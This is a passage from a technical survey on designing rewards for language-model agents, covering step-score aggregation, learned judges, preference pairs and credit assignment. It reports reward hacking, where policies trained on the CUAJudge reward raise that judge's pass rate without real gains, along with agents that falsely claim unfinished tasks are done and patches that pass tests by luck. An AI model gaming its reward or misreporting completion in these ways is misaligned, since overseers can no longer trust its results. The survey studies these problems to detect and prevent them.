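If 70% of the runs with a similar step succeeded, against 50% overall, the step gets a δ of +0.2. This way, a useful step keeps its credit even if it followed a mistake. But δ measures only association, so a polite closing message may get a high δ because agents mostly write one after they have succeeded. *SPRM* uses δ as an additional training signal for a PRM, not as the whole reward.

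### What a learned rule can express

The sum, the mean, the minimum and the product all ignore the order of the steps. A learned rule can take the order into account, but so can a simple formula. One rule that Wang, Guan and colleagues tried on mathematics problems rewards runs of good steps. Each good step adds the length of the current run, and each bad step subtracts 1. A solution with the steps good, good, bad, good gets 1 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 3, while bad, good, good, good gets −1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 5. This rule did slightly worse than the geometric mean. The advantage of a learned rule is that nobody has to guess beforehand which patterns matter.

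Interactions between steps are hard to write as a formula. For example, cancelling an order is right if the customer agreed earlier and wrong otherwise, and a bad step matters less if a later one repairs it. A model that reads both steps can learn these interactions from data.

A model that reads only the step scores often can't tell a serious error from a minor one. For example, a refund run that lost money and one that only contained a typo can have identical step scores. If 80% of training runs with those scores ended well, a fitted model would give both runs about a 0.8 chance of success. To tell them apart, the model needs information beyond the step scores as well as a better rule.

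Yu and colleagues let their process reward model read the solver's internal states, but then simply pool the step scores. Other developers describe the whole run to the model that scores it.

### A rubric for the whole run

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, built a judge of this kind for agents that fix bugs in software. For each bug, a language model first writes a rubric with several weighted criteria. They cover which files and functions are relevant, what kind of edit the bug calls for, whether the agent avoids pointless test runs, and how many steps are reasonable. The judge reads the finished run and rates from 0 to 1 how well it meets each criterion. If q_k is the rating for criterion k and w_k its weight, the run score is

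s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

The judge learns from pairs of runs. In some pairs, the preferred run passes the software's tests and the other fails. In others, both runs are plausible, and a language model chooses the one in which the agent worked in a better way. Training pushes the preferred run's score above the other's, using the same kind of loss as Christiano and colleagues.

Reading the whole run doesn't remove the problem of good parts making up for bad ones, because s is still a weighted sum. An agent that edits the wrong function can earn points for being quick and tidy. Han and colleagues therefore combine s with the test result:

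R = (1 − γ)s if the tests fail

R = γ + (1 − γ)s if the tests pass

The constant γ is between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.7, a failing run gets at most 0.3 and a passing run at least 0.7, so a failing run can never outrank a passing one, however tidy its steps are. A bad patch that the tests wrongly accept therefore also ranks above every failing run, however low its rubric scores are.

If all the runs in a GRPO group fail, or all of them pass, γ cancels out and the advantages depend entirely on the rubric. The policy can then learn even from bugs it never fixes, but a flawed rubric also does the most damage in these groups.

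On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Han and colleagues compared this reward with the test result alone.

| Reward | Solved, 4B model | Solved, 30B model | Tokens per issue, 4B | Tokens per issue, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% | 29,800 | 30,600 |
| Tests and rubric | 38.9% | 63.5% | 26,800 | 27,600 |

The two gains are each about 12 to 14 solved issues. Either could be due to chance, but both are in the same direction, and the policies also wrote about 10% less.

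The judge can also guide an agent while it works. The agent proposes several next actions, the judge scores the run so far with each of them added, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. This raised the 30B model from 63.5% to 71.2% with 128 executions per issue, while sampling several complete runs reached 69.9% with 392. The judge had learned to compare whole runs, but it was apparently also useful on unfinished ones.

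### How SeekJudge computes its reward

SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues built to judge agents that operate a computer through its screen, combines a small learned model with step scores. One language model with 9 billion parameters plays four roles. Two of them write a text timeline of the run, noting what the agent clicked at each step and what changed on the screen. The third reads the timeline and writes questions about particular screenshots, and the fourth answers them by looking at one screenshot at a time. Wan and colleagues split the work this way because too many images make a judge less accurate. When they gave another judge more and more screenshots of the same run, its F1 fell from 68 to 61, although the decisive screenshot was always among them.

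SeekJudge then gives the run seven scores from 0 to 100:

- how likely it is that the goal is impossible
- how ambiguous the instruction is
- how appropriately the agent explored
- how much of its path was redundant
- how reliable the evidence of success is
- how reliable the evidence of failure is
- how much of the goal the agent completed correctly

A gradient-boosted regressor combines these scores into one run score. It consists of 200 decision trees, each of which applies at most two yes-or-no tests in a row, such as whether completion is above 60 and then whether the evidence of failure is below 30. Each tree adds a small correction to the total of the trees before it. Because a tree can use two scores together, the regressor can learn relationships that a weighted sum can't represent, for example that signs of success count for less when there are also strong signs of failure.

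Wan and colleagues also constrain the regressor so that its output never falls when one of the seven scores improves. Without this constraint, the regressor could learn from a spurious pattern in the data to rate a run higher for taking a more redundant path, and the policy would learn to take unnecessary steps.

For training, the regressor uses only five of the seven scores. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the scores for an impossible goal and an ambiguous instruction should be equal across the group and can't help rank the attempts. Wan and colleagues fitted this version on about 1,000 runs of the untrained policies and then left it unchanged. The labels came from the rule-based checks of OSWorld, a set of computer tasks in which a program inspects the result, so fitting the rule still required an outcome check.

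In addition, SeekJudge puts each step into one of nine classes, and a table written by people gives each class a step score.

| Class | When it applies | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Completes a part of the goal | +0.15 |
| Correct decision | Picks the right option when the choice isn't obvious from the text | +0.10 |
| Error correction | Reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 |
| Neutral | Belongs to the correct approach but fits no other class | 0 |
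| Off path | Takes a detour or follows a wrong strategy | −0.05 |
| Missed correction | Continues despite a clear warning on the screen | −0.05 |
| Meaningless | Repeats an action with the same result for no reason | −0.05 |
| Wrong action | Causes a wrong result, or one that a later step relies on | −0.15 |
| False claim | Reports an unfinished task as done, if no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 |

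The reward adds the mean step score to the regressor's run score S, with a weight of 2:

R = S + 2 × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

No step score is further than 0.15 from zero, so the steps can change the reward by at most 0.30 in either direction.

The judge's input includes the rest of the run, so its labels can distinguish the two refund cases. If the agent sends the money to the wrong account, the judge would probably label the steps neutral, neutral, wrong action and neutral. Their mean is −0.0375, which lowers the reward by 0.075. In the case with the mistyped number, the labels would probably be neutral, neutral, off path and milestone. Their mean is +0.025, which raises the reward by 0.05. Most of the difference between the two rewards should still come from S.

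Neutral steps also weakly dilute the step term by pulling its mean towards zero. Four extra ones would halve both the penalty for the lost money, to −0.0375, and the bonus for the successful refund. The term therefore encourages short successes, but gives an agent that has made a serious error a small incentive to prolong the run.

### What policies learned from SeekJudge

Wan and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on three groups of OSWorld tasks: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. They compared SeekJudge with OSWorld's rule-based reward and with two other model judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, which give only a yes or no. The table shows each policy's average success on test tasks, always measured with the rule-based checks.

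| Reward in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

On average, SeekJudge did 3.3 points better than the rule-based reward, even though the rules also graded the test. But on the training tasks, the rule-based reward led by more than seven points with both policies. Each group had only 12 to 24 training tasks, so the policies trained on the rules may have learned those tasks more than the general skill.

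Wan and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 2.0 points in test success from three pairs of training runs, where both runs in a pair used the same reward. The gap between two rewards, averaged over six settings, then has a standard error of 1.15 points. The observed gain of 3.3 points is 2.9 times that, so it is probably real, although three pairs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

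The evidence for the step term is weaker, because it comes from one policy, UI-TARS, on one group of tasks, Impress.

| Reward | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Rule-based, yes or no | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, run score only | 33.6% |
| SeekJudge, run score and mean step score | 38.8% |

Adding the step scores raised success from 33.6% to 38.8%. With one training run for each setup, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the 5.2-point gain is less than two standard errors. The finer-grained run score did worse than a yes-or-no score, but that difference is probably noise too. Wan and colleagues tried only a weight of 2.

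They also tested how much the regressor depended on its OSWorld labels by fitting a version on other collections of runs. That version brought Impress success to 36.5%, still 6.1 points higher than with the rule-based reward.

The step scores helped, which is surprising given how often they are wrong. The 9-billion-parameter judge finds 33% of the steps that people marked as errors, and 45% of the steps it flags are errors, for an F1 of 38.0. Averaging over the run may reduce the effect of some of these mistakes. The step term also rewards milestones, which this F1 doesn't measure.

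*VeriGate* (2026) objects to this kind of averaging because combining all step scores into one number lets a single biased score distort the whole run's reward and discards the information about which step was good. Wan and colleagues tested an alternative that gives each step the run's reward plus twice its own step score, but it brought no consistent gain. Average test success fell by 3.4 points for UI-TARS and changed by less than 0.3 points for Qwen3-VL. On the operating-system tasks, it fell by 10.0 points for one policy and rose by 10.3 for the other.

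To look for reward hacking, Wan and colleagues also graded Qwen3-VL's training runs with the rule-based checks. If the pass rate rises faster under the judge than under the rules, the policy may be learning to pass the judge's grading without getting better at the tasks.

| Judge | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rules' pass rate | Unconfirmed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
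| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

With CUAJudge, most of the apparent progress was probably reward hacking. Some of the progress that the rules didn't confirm may still be real, since the rules make mistakes. On another set of computer tasks, a person reviewed 71 disagreements between the rules and a strong model judge and sided with the judge in 48. But training lasted only 75 updates, and some of the mathematics policies in earlier experiments started hacking much later than that.

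### When labels for whole runs are enough

SeekJudge's regressor and the reward model of Christiano and colleagues both learn from labels for whole runs or stretches of behaviour. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning without step labels doesn't require far more data, even though step labels contain more information.

Suppose a developer has n recorded runs of H steps each, and knows only the total reward of each run. The developer chooses the reward function r̂ whose totals come closest to the known ones, by least squares. Let J(π) be the true average total reward of a policy π, and let J_r̂(π) be the average that r̂ predicts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

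|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where c is a constant and M is the number of reward functions the developer considers. C measures coverage. For every situation and action, one divides how often π ends up in that situation and takes that action by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The label of a run is the sum of the rewards of its steps.
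- The runs are independent, and one fixed policy produced all of them beforehand.
- The true reward function is among those the developer considers.
- The current situation contains everything that affects later rewards and events.

If r̂ fits the totals of all runs, it can't have large errors that cancel each other in common situations. Suppose it overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates a later step by 0.3. The total is still right for a run that contains both steps. But when many runs reach the same situation by different routes and continue in different ways, the overrated beginning also occurs with other endings, and those totals will be wrong.

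C can also be much smaller than the same ratio computed over whole runs. Suppose a run has 20 choices between two options, and no choice affects later situations. The old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first option. The ratio is at most 2 for each situation and action, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole run. Earlier analyses depended on that larger number. Process supervision, which labels each step, needs the same kind of coverage that C measures. The extra data needed when only totals are available therefore grows as a power of the run's length, not exponentially.

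The last assumption is the difficult one for language model agents. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that if the situation includes all the text so far, the two kinds of coverage become the same. Each history is then a separate situation, and C in the example goes back up to a million. The theorem is useful for a tool-using agent only if a short description of the situation is enough, such as the state of the order database and what the customer has agreed to.

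The result extends to preferences between pairs of runs under the Bradley-Terry model. The bound then includes the factor e^(2V), where V is the largest possible run score. The factor is about 7 for V = 1 and about 22,000 for V = 5, so the guarantee is almost useless when V is large.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also compare two ways to turn rollouts into step rewards. The first rewards each step with its advantage, which is how much better the step is than the average action of some reference policy in the same situation. Maximising the sum of these advantages leads to the best policy for any choice of reference policy. The second rewards each step with the expected total reward after it, which can lead to a policy that loses at least a third of the maximum reward. This is another argument for adding up progress rather than chances of success.

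The work above uses existing data, whereas *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that collects its own data as it learns. The paper gives an algorithm that works with whole-run rewards under similar conditions, but it also constructs a two-step task where learning from such rewards requires a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of runs needed for that task grows only with the square of the number of features.

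### Whole-solution and step-by-step judges in 14 subjects

The theory leaves open which kind of judge works better in practice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four kinds of judge on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. Two gave scores directly. One scored the whole solution, and the other scored each step and aggregated the scores by taking the minimum. The other two judges wrote out their reasoning first. One then decided whether the whole solution was right, while the other checked it step by step and stopped at the first error.

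In mathematics, the direct step-by-step judge did better than the direct whole-solution judge, as earlier work had found. Across the 14 subjects, the two were about equal. The judge that reasoned about the whole solution did best overall, and the one that reasoned step by step was not competitive.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor performance of step-by-step judges partly to errors that the solver later corrects. In their mathematics test data, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. Step-by-step judges did particularly badly on these solutions. Larger ones did worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they more closely followed training data in which a solution counts as failed after its first error. The whole-solution judges improved with size.

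The paper also argues that errors accumulate in long solutions, and proves that the error of a step-by-step judge grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The matching theorem for whole-solution judges is less informative because it assumes that the random part of their error doesn't grow with length. The experiments give mixed support for this argument. Across subjects, the judge that reasoned step by step helped less where solutions were longer (correlation −0.61), but the correlation was only −0.06 for the direct step-by-step judge.

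The comparison also put the step-by-step judges at a disadvantage. Their labels came from a language model, mostly through the data of Zeng and colleagues, in which many labels marking an error were wrong. The labels for whole solutions came from the known answers. Lee and colleagues also kept a written judgment for training only if it agreed with the labels, which removed many long solutions. That left 94,156 examples for the judge that reasoned step by step, compared with 171,780 for the one that judged whole solutions.

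Lee and colleagues still recommend a direct step-by-step judge for short solutions with clean step labels, and a judge that reasons about the whole solution for long ones with frequent recoveries. Agents' runs usually resemble the second case, but none of these experiments involved tools.

### How learned rules fail

The most obvious shortcut a learned rule can pick up is run length. Han and colleagues note that longer runs generally have lower success rates, so a model can predict success fairly well just by favoring short runs. This does little harm when the model only describes existing runs, but a policy trained on its scores could learn to give up early. The constraint in SeekJudge prevents redundancy from raising the run score, but the regressor can still penalize redundancy too heavily.

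Developers can test for shortcuts by changing the runs. Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution and replaced all the others with steps from other solutions. The whole-solution judges became much less accurate, so they had not relied on the final answer alone. With an agent, developers could keep the closing message, replace the tool calls with those from a failed run, and see whether the score falls.

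Drift is harder to test for in advance. A regressor fitted to the runs of an untrained policy has no data on the behaviour that training will produce, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the regressor overrates. When Wan and colleagues fitted their regressor on one collection of runs and applied it to another, its F1 was at most about four points below that of their standard version. But the policies that produced those runs weren't trained to raise the regressor's score.

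The usual solution is to collect new labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. This may not be enough if the reward model and the policy learn separately. Chen and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck following a wrong reward model and never collect the runs that would reveal the mistake. Their algorithm fits the rewards and the values of future actions together, and favours optimistic estimates so that the policy keeps exploring.

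Learned rules are also harder to audit. With the minimum, a developer can point to the one step that decided a run's score. With SeekJudge, they can see which of the seven scores was low and how the trees used it, but must still find out why a language model gave that score. A rubric is easier to read, but Han and colleagues have a model write a new one for every bug, with its own weights, so a developer who has checked one rubric knows little about the next.

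## Turning scored runs into preference pairs

A developer can use run scores only to decide which of two runs is better, and then train the policy on these preference pairs instead of using the scores directly as rewards. This can take much less compute. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic questions both ways. Training on pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) took under 16 hours on four graphics processors. GRPO, which uses the scores as rewards, took more than 40 hours and reached the same accuracy, 57.3%.

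### Choosing the pairs

The developer first has the policy attempt each task several times and scores every run. The attempts need to differ in quality, or there is nothing to learn from comparing them. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether judges can pick the better of two tool-using runs. About 70% of its runs are natural attempts, generated by varying the model, the prompt and the randomness of sampling. Most of the others are good runs that a language model made slightly worse, and in the remaining 8% a program inserted a mistake, such as repeating a failed call unchanged.

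Eight runs of a task allow 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, but these overlap because each run appears in seven of them. Pairing only the highest-scoring run with the lowest-scoring one gives the largest gap in score but also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight runs are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest and lowest scores then differ by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.11 for two runs picked at random. A minimum gap of 0.2 would remove 84% of the random pairs but keep most of the highest-against-lowest pairs, even though none of them reflects a real difference. The minimum gap should therefore increase with the number of runs a developer samples.

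The minimum gap also has to suit the aggregation rule. In the refund example, the mean step scores of the three runs differ by 0.04 to 0.09, so a minimum gap of 0.1 removes every pair. The same threshold keeps both pairs that include run A when runs are compared by their lowest step score, and all three pairs when they are compared by the sum.

Ties are common when step scores are coarse. If a judge marks each step −1, 0 or +1 and a run's score is its lowest step score, all runs with at least one bad step tie. Developers can drop tied pairs, but Wang and colleagues review them. In their method, three judges rate each run from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. A further review follows if the ratings differ by two or more, if the judges disagree about a serious fault such as an invented tool result, or if two runs tie. Wang and colleagues leave out cases that are still unclear after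 the review.

The last step before training is to check that each pair labels the right run as better. Plan-RewardBench has a judge compare the two runs side by side and keeps the pair only if the verdict matches the scores. If two judges each pick the better run 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of those agreements are right. If they share a bias, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the label is right.

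### How well judges choose between runs

Plan-RewardBench has 1,171 pairs that test whether an agent refuses harmful requests, notices when no tool can help, plans well and recovers from errors. Two people independently chose the better run in 291 of the pairs. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals. These figures don't measure whether the two people agreed with the benchmark's labels, which came from language models. Wang and colleagues list only two judging models, so one model apparently gave at least two of the three ratings.

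The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the preferred run in 70.0% of cases, averaged over seven groups of tasks, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 69.2%. GPT-5 was right on 84.8% of the refusals but on only 45.8% of the hardest plans, which unfold over several exchanges with the user. Several judges did worse than guessing when their input was longer than 32,000 tokens, although few pairs can be that long, since runs average no more than about 6,600 tokens in any group. The number of turns mattered less. Language model judges were right 60% of the time on runs of up to five turns and 66% on runs of more than 30.

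Some of the errors were systematic. Judges tended to prefer runs with needless tool calls, give credit for retrying a failed call unchanged, and reward an agent for finishing the original plan after the user had changed the request. Unlike random errors, these biases don't partly average out over many pairs, so a policy trained on such pairs would learn to make needless calls.

The pairs in the benchmark are deliberately hard, so judges probably do better on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of four runs on BFCL. Random picks scored 49.3%, Qwen-Plus's picks 55.1% and a perfect judge's picks 61.5%. Qwen-Plus, which is right on 70% of the hard pairs, therefore achieved about half of the possible gain.

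### When the rules disagree about a pair

The choice of aggregation rule can reverse a pair. The table shows which of the three refund runs each rule prefers.

| Pair | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B | A |
| B and C | C | B | B | B |
| A and C | C | A | C | C |

The mean and the minimum disagree on both pairs that include run A. Taking a majority vote of all three rules on each pair doesn't settle the ranking, because it places A above B, B above C and C above A. This cycle is an example of Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Adding up the ranks gives a three-way tie, because each run comes first under one rule, second under another and third under the other.

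Training on all three majority verdicts gives the policy no information about which run is best. Satisfying all three under the Bradley-Terry model would require R_A > R_B > R_C > R_A, which is impossible, and the model's best fit gives all three runs the same score. Each run wins one pair and loses one, so the effects cancel at the start of training.

A developer could keep only the pairs on which all the rules agree. These three rules don't all agree on any pair, and if the sum is dropped, the other two agree only that B is better than C. Knowing the outcome helps more than adding another rule. If the money went to the wrong account, A belongs in last place, and the developer only has to decide whether B is better than C.

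### What DPO ignores

Let W be the preferred run and L the rejected one. The policy in training is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. For whole runs, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(z)

z = β × [log(π(W) / π_ref(W)) − log(π(L) / π_ref(L))]

The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the frozen copy. The log-probability of a run is a sum over the agent's actions:

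log π(run) = log π(a₁ | h₁) + … + log π(a_T | h_T)

Here a_t is the action in step t, and h_t is everything the agent has seen before that action. The sum has no terms for the tools' replies because the policy doesn't generate them.

The run scores don't appear in the loss either and only determine which run is W. Under the minimum, B beats A by 0.45, C beats A by 0.40, and B beats C by 0.05, but all three pairs start with the same weight.

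The loss also contains no information about where the error is. An update pushes the log-probability of every action in W up, and that of every action in L down, with the same weight:

β × (1 − σ(z))

At the start of training z is zero, so this is β/2 for every step of every pair.

When B beats A under the minimum, training pushes all four of A's steps down equally, although the judge gave three of them 0.95. If both runs begin with exactly the same lookup, the push down from A and the push up from B cancel on that step, so training penalizes A's sound steps only after the runs diverge. In the version where the agent mistypes the order number, step 4 finds the right order and pays the customer, and training makes this repair less likely after a typo. If the developer uses the mean instead, A beats B, and training reinforces A's bad step along with the good ones.

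Other pairs can correct some of this. If a sound step is equally common in preferred and rejected runs, training at first neither raises nor lowers its probability, provided that the model generalises from one run to the other. But the problem isn't rare, since Fan and colleagues found many correct steps in failed runs. Recoveries may be affected most, because they occur only in runs that contain an error.

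*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the loss to deal with this problem in agents that operate a phone. People carried out 151 tasks twice, once as a user who values privacy and once as a user who values convenience. Both runs complete the task and differ mainly in a few steps, such as refusing a permission. The method aligns the two runs, gives each pair of steps its own loss, and multiplies z by a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the gap between the steps' scores, so training takes into account both where the runs differ and by how much.

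The weights raised a measure of compliance with the user's privacy preference from 31.9 to 38.9. Because the runs have different lengths, Lin and colleagues fill the gaps with placeholders. Ignoring the positions where the preferred run has a placeholder raised compliance further, to 46.2. Ignoring them could be a drawback when a run is better because it leaves something out. In the refund example, B is preferable to C because it avoids repeated lookups, but five of C's eight steps would line up with placeholders in B, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

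### When process and outcome conflict

Jiao and colleagues pair solutions that reach the right answer with solutions that don't, and always prefer the right one, regardless of the step scores. Among the solutions with the right answer, they also pair those whose products of step scores differ by at least a minimum gap. If every attempt at a task fails, the task provides no pairs.

The added pairs helped modestly. The table compares training on the outcome pairs alone with training on both kinds.

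| Model and test | Outcome pairs | With process pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LogiQA-v2 (logic) | 53.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-2B, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, MATH | 46.3% | 46.8% |

GPT-4 compared the reasoning of both versions of the Llama model on 261 logic questions that both had answered correctly. It preferred the reasoning of the version trained with process pairs 68% of the time and rated it more concise in nearly 60% of cases. The product of step scores favours short solutions, so some of the preference may be for brevity.

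In a weighted sum, such as the mixtures of Qiu and colleagues and of Han and colleagues, the outcome's weight w must be at least one half to ensure that no failed run outranks a successful one. With a smaller weight, a failed run outranks a successful one if its process score is higher by more than w / (1 − w), which is 0.25 when w = 0.2. If run A loses the money, its mean step score is still 0.09 higher than run C's, so any w above about 0.08 ranks A last. Unlike the method of Jiao and colleagues, a weighted sum also ranks failed runs against each other, so it can produce pairs from tasks that the policy never solves.

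Gating counts the process only if the outcome is good enough, as in *Guided by Trajectories*, where the tools are a search engine and a code interpreter. A run that passes the gate gets

R = answer score + α × run score

The answer score is an F1 measure of the words the answer shares with the correct one, and any overlap opens the gate. If α is 1, a partly right answer with an answer score of 0.3 and a run score of 0.9 gets 1.2, while a fully right answer with a run score of 0.1 gets 1.1. The paper caps the total reward, which can limit this effect. A gate that opens only for a fully right answer would prevent it.

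The run score comes from a reward model trained on pairs of original and repaired runs. A language model repairs a poor run, and the repaired version is preferred to the original if it passes a quality check. The repaired run must reach the right answer, and the check then rates its length, its repetitiveness and whether it avoids words such as "maybe" and "recheck". The run score may therefore reward short, confident text as much as good tool use. After training, the policy's runs averaged 251 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a similar method without the run score.

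Removing the run score from the reward lowered the average over four tests from 35.0% to 29.0%. Most of this drop comes from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where correct answers fell from seven to one. The average over the other three tests fell by 1.3 points.

### Passing by luck

Gating and ranking by outcome first both rely on the outcome to separate good runs from bad, but a program can pass its tests for poor reasons. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,136 runs in which coding agents passed the tests on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the system merges several other passing runs into a graph of known ways to solve it. It then compares a run with the graph, and gives higher scores to agents that move methodically from reading the code to editing it and testing the result.

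By this measure, 20.2% of the passing runs were ideal, 69.1% were solid and 10.7% were lucky. The share of lucky runs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 lucky runs by cause:

| Type of lucky run | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Quick edit without any testing | 19 |
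| Valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Very long, aimless exploration | 5 |

The valid but unusual solutions probably don't belong on this list. Without them, the share of lucky runs is 9.4%.

Five runs of one task, fixing a bug in a web request library, all passed but scored 88, 67, 33, 32 and 22 out of 100. In the best run, the agent found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and ran the relevant tests. In the run that scored 33, it made an edit and stopped without testing. In the two lowest-scoring runs, it apparently never edited the faulty file. In one, it only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and in the other, it read and searched files for 34 steps. Their passing suggests a problem with the tests or the records as much as it suggests luck. If preferences were based on the outcome alone, all five runs would tie, and each would be preferred to any failed run.

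A developer could use these scores to build pairs among the passing runs, for example by preferring the run that scored 88 over the one that scored 22. Sahoo and colleagues did not test whether this trains a better agent. Their score also rewards similarity to earlier successes, so it could discourage new solutions. If an incomplete fix passes while a careful but failed attempt comes closer to a real solution, only better tests can correct the ranking, because outcome-first ranking never compares the process of a passing run with that of a failing one.

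### Whole runs, single steps or groups of steps

A pair can consist of parts of runs instead of whole ones. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hierarchical Preference Learning, which trains agents on three kinds of pairs, all of which compare the policy's output with expert runs by GPT-4o.

- For whole runs, the policy attempts the same task, and the expert's run is preferred if the policy's outcome is worse.
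- For single steps, the policy takes over at some point in the expert's run and finishes the task. The loss compares everything from that step onwards.
- For groups, a language model divides the expert's run into short subtasks, such as going to the sink and cleaning an apple. The policy attempts the same number of steps from the same starting point, and the loss compares only those steps.

Pairs of groups protect sound steps better. In the refund example, such a pair could start just before step 3 of run A and compare the transfer to the wrong account with a transfer to the right one. The loss would exclude the sound steps before and after. As with rollouts, the developer would need to restart the agent from that exact starting point.

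Gao and colleagues argue that groups also offer a better balance between bias and variance. N expert runs of T steps each yield N pairs of whole runs, or about NT / k pairs of k-step groups. If the groups are independent, the variance of the average loss falls to about k / T of its value for whole runs, which is a tenth for groups of three steps in runs of 30. However, groups from one run are probably not independent, because they share the same task and history.

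The price is bias, because a comparison of groups ignores what happens afterwards. The paper bounds this bias by

2 × β × R_max × γ^k / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. With the paper's β of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, groups would need 39 steps to bring the bound below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, they would need 637. The longest runs in the experiments have 30 steps, and their only reward comes at the end, which calls for a γ close to 1. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for these tasks.

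The claim that groups have much lower variance than single steps is also doubtful. In the proof's formulas, the variance is at most proportional to 1 / (NT) for steps and is proportional to k / (NT) for groups, so groups shouldn't gain an advantage as runs get longer.

The experiments are more informative. They cover online shopping, database queries and household tasks in a text-based simulation. The table shows two models' average scores and the number of model calls it took to build the household-task pairs with the smaller model.

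| Training | Model calls | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert only | 0 | 52.0 | 60.9 |
| Pairs of whole runs | 30,000 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Pairs of single steps | 750,000 | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| All three kinds of pairs | 221,000 for the groups alone | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Pairs built from single steps did no better than pairs built from whole runs, although they took 25 times as many calls. One reason may be that Gao and colleagues use only five rollouts for each estimate, which makes judgments of single steps very noisy. Another may be that these "step" pairs include every later step, so they still penalize sound steps that follow a bad one.

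Using all three kinds of pairs raised results by three to four points over the best single kind. Most of this gain came from the household tasks. In familiar rooms, the larger model's success rate rose from 73.1% with step pairs to 82.6% with all three kinds, while on database queries it rose only from 67.2% to 68.5%. Groups may suit household tasks because these divide into subtasks, such as finding, cleaning and putting away an object.

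The groups account for only part of the improvement, because the full method also starts with short, easy groups and adds harder ones later. Without this ordering, the larger model's average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 in a separate comparison. Still, removing the pairs of groups lowered performance more than removing either of the other kinds of pairs. The division into subtasks didn't have to be precise. Cutting the expert's runs into blocks of three steps gave the larger model an average of 66.3, one point less than having a language model find the subtasks.

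## Assigning credit to the steps of a long run

Comparing short groups of steps limits how many sound steps are penalized for a mistake, whereas plain GRPO can penalize every step in a failed run. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls and fails because of a mistake at call 38, while half of the runs in its group succeed. All 40 calls then get an advantage of −1, including the 37 sound calls before the mistake.

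As with preference pairs, successful runs that contain the same sound calls can offset these penalties, but that can take many runs. If a call raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a developer needs about 800 runs with the call and 800 without it for the difference in success rates to be twice its standard error. Several of the studies below compare only eight runs of a task at a time. They give the steps of each run different advantages to get more information from it.

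### Discounting

The simplest remedy is to pass less of the reward back to earlier steps. With a discount factor γ, step t of a run of T steps gets

γ^(T−t) × R

The first of 40 steps receives 0.68 of the final reward if γ is 0.99 and 0.14 if it is 0.95. The discount depends only on how close a step is to the end, not on whether it caused the result. At γ = 0.95, the failed run's advantage of −1 becomes −0.14 for the first call and −0.90 for the mistake at call 38. The two harmless calls after the mistake receive larger penalties, −0.95 and −1. A mistake at call 2 would have received only −0.14.

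Discounting also favours short runs. At γ = 0.95, the first step of a successful run gets a credit of 0.38 if the run has 20 steps and 0.14 if it has 40. This discourages useful checks as well as needless lookups.

### Predicting the outcome with a critic

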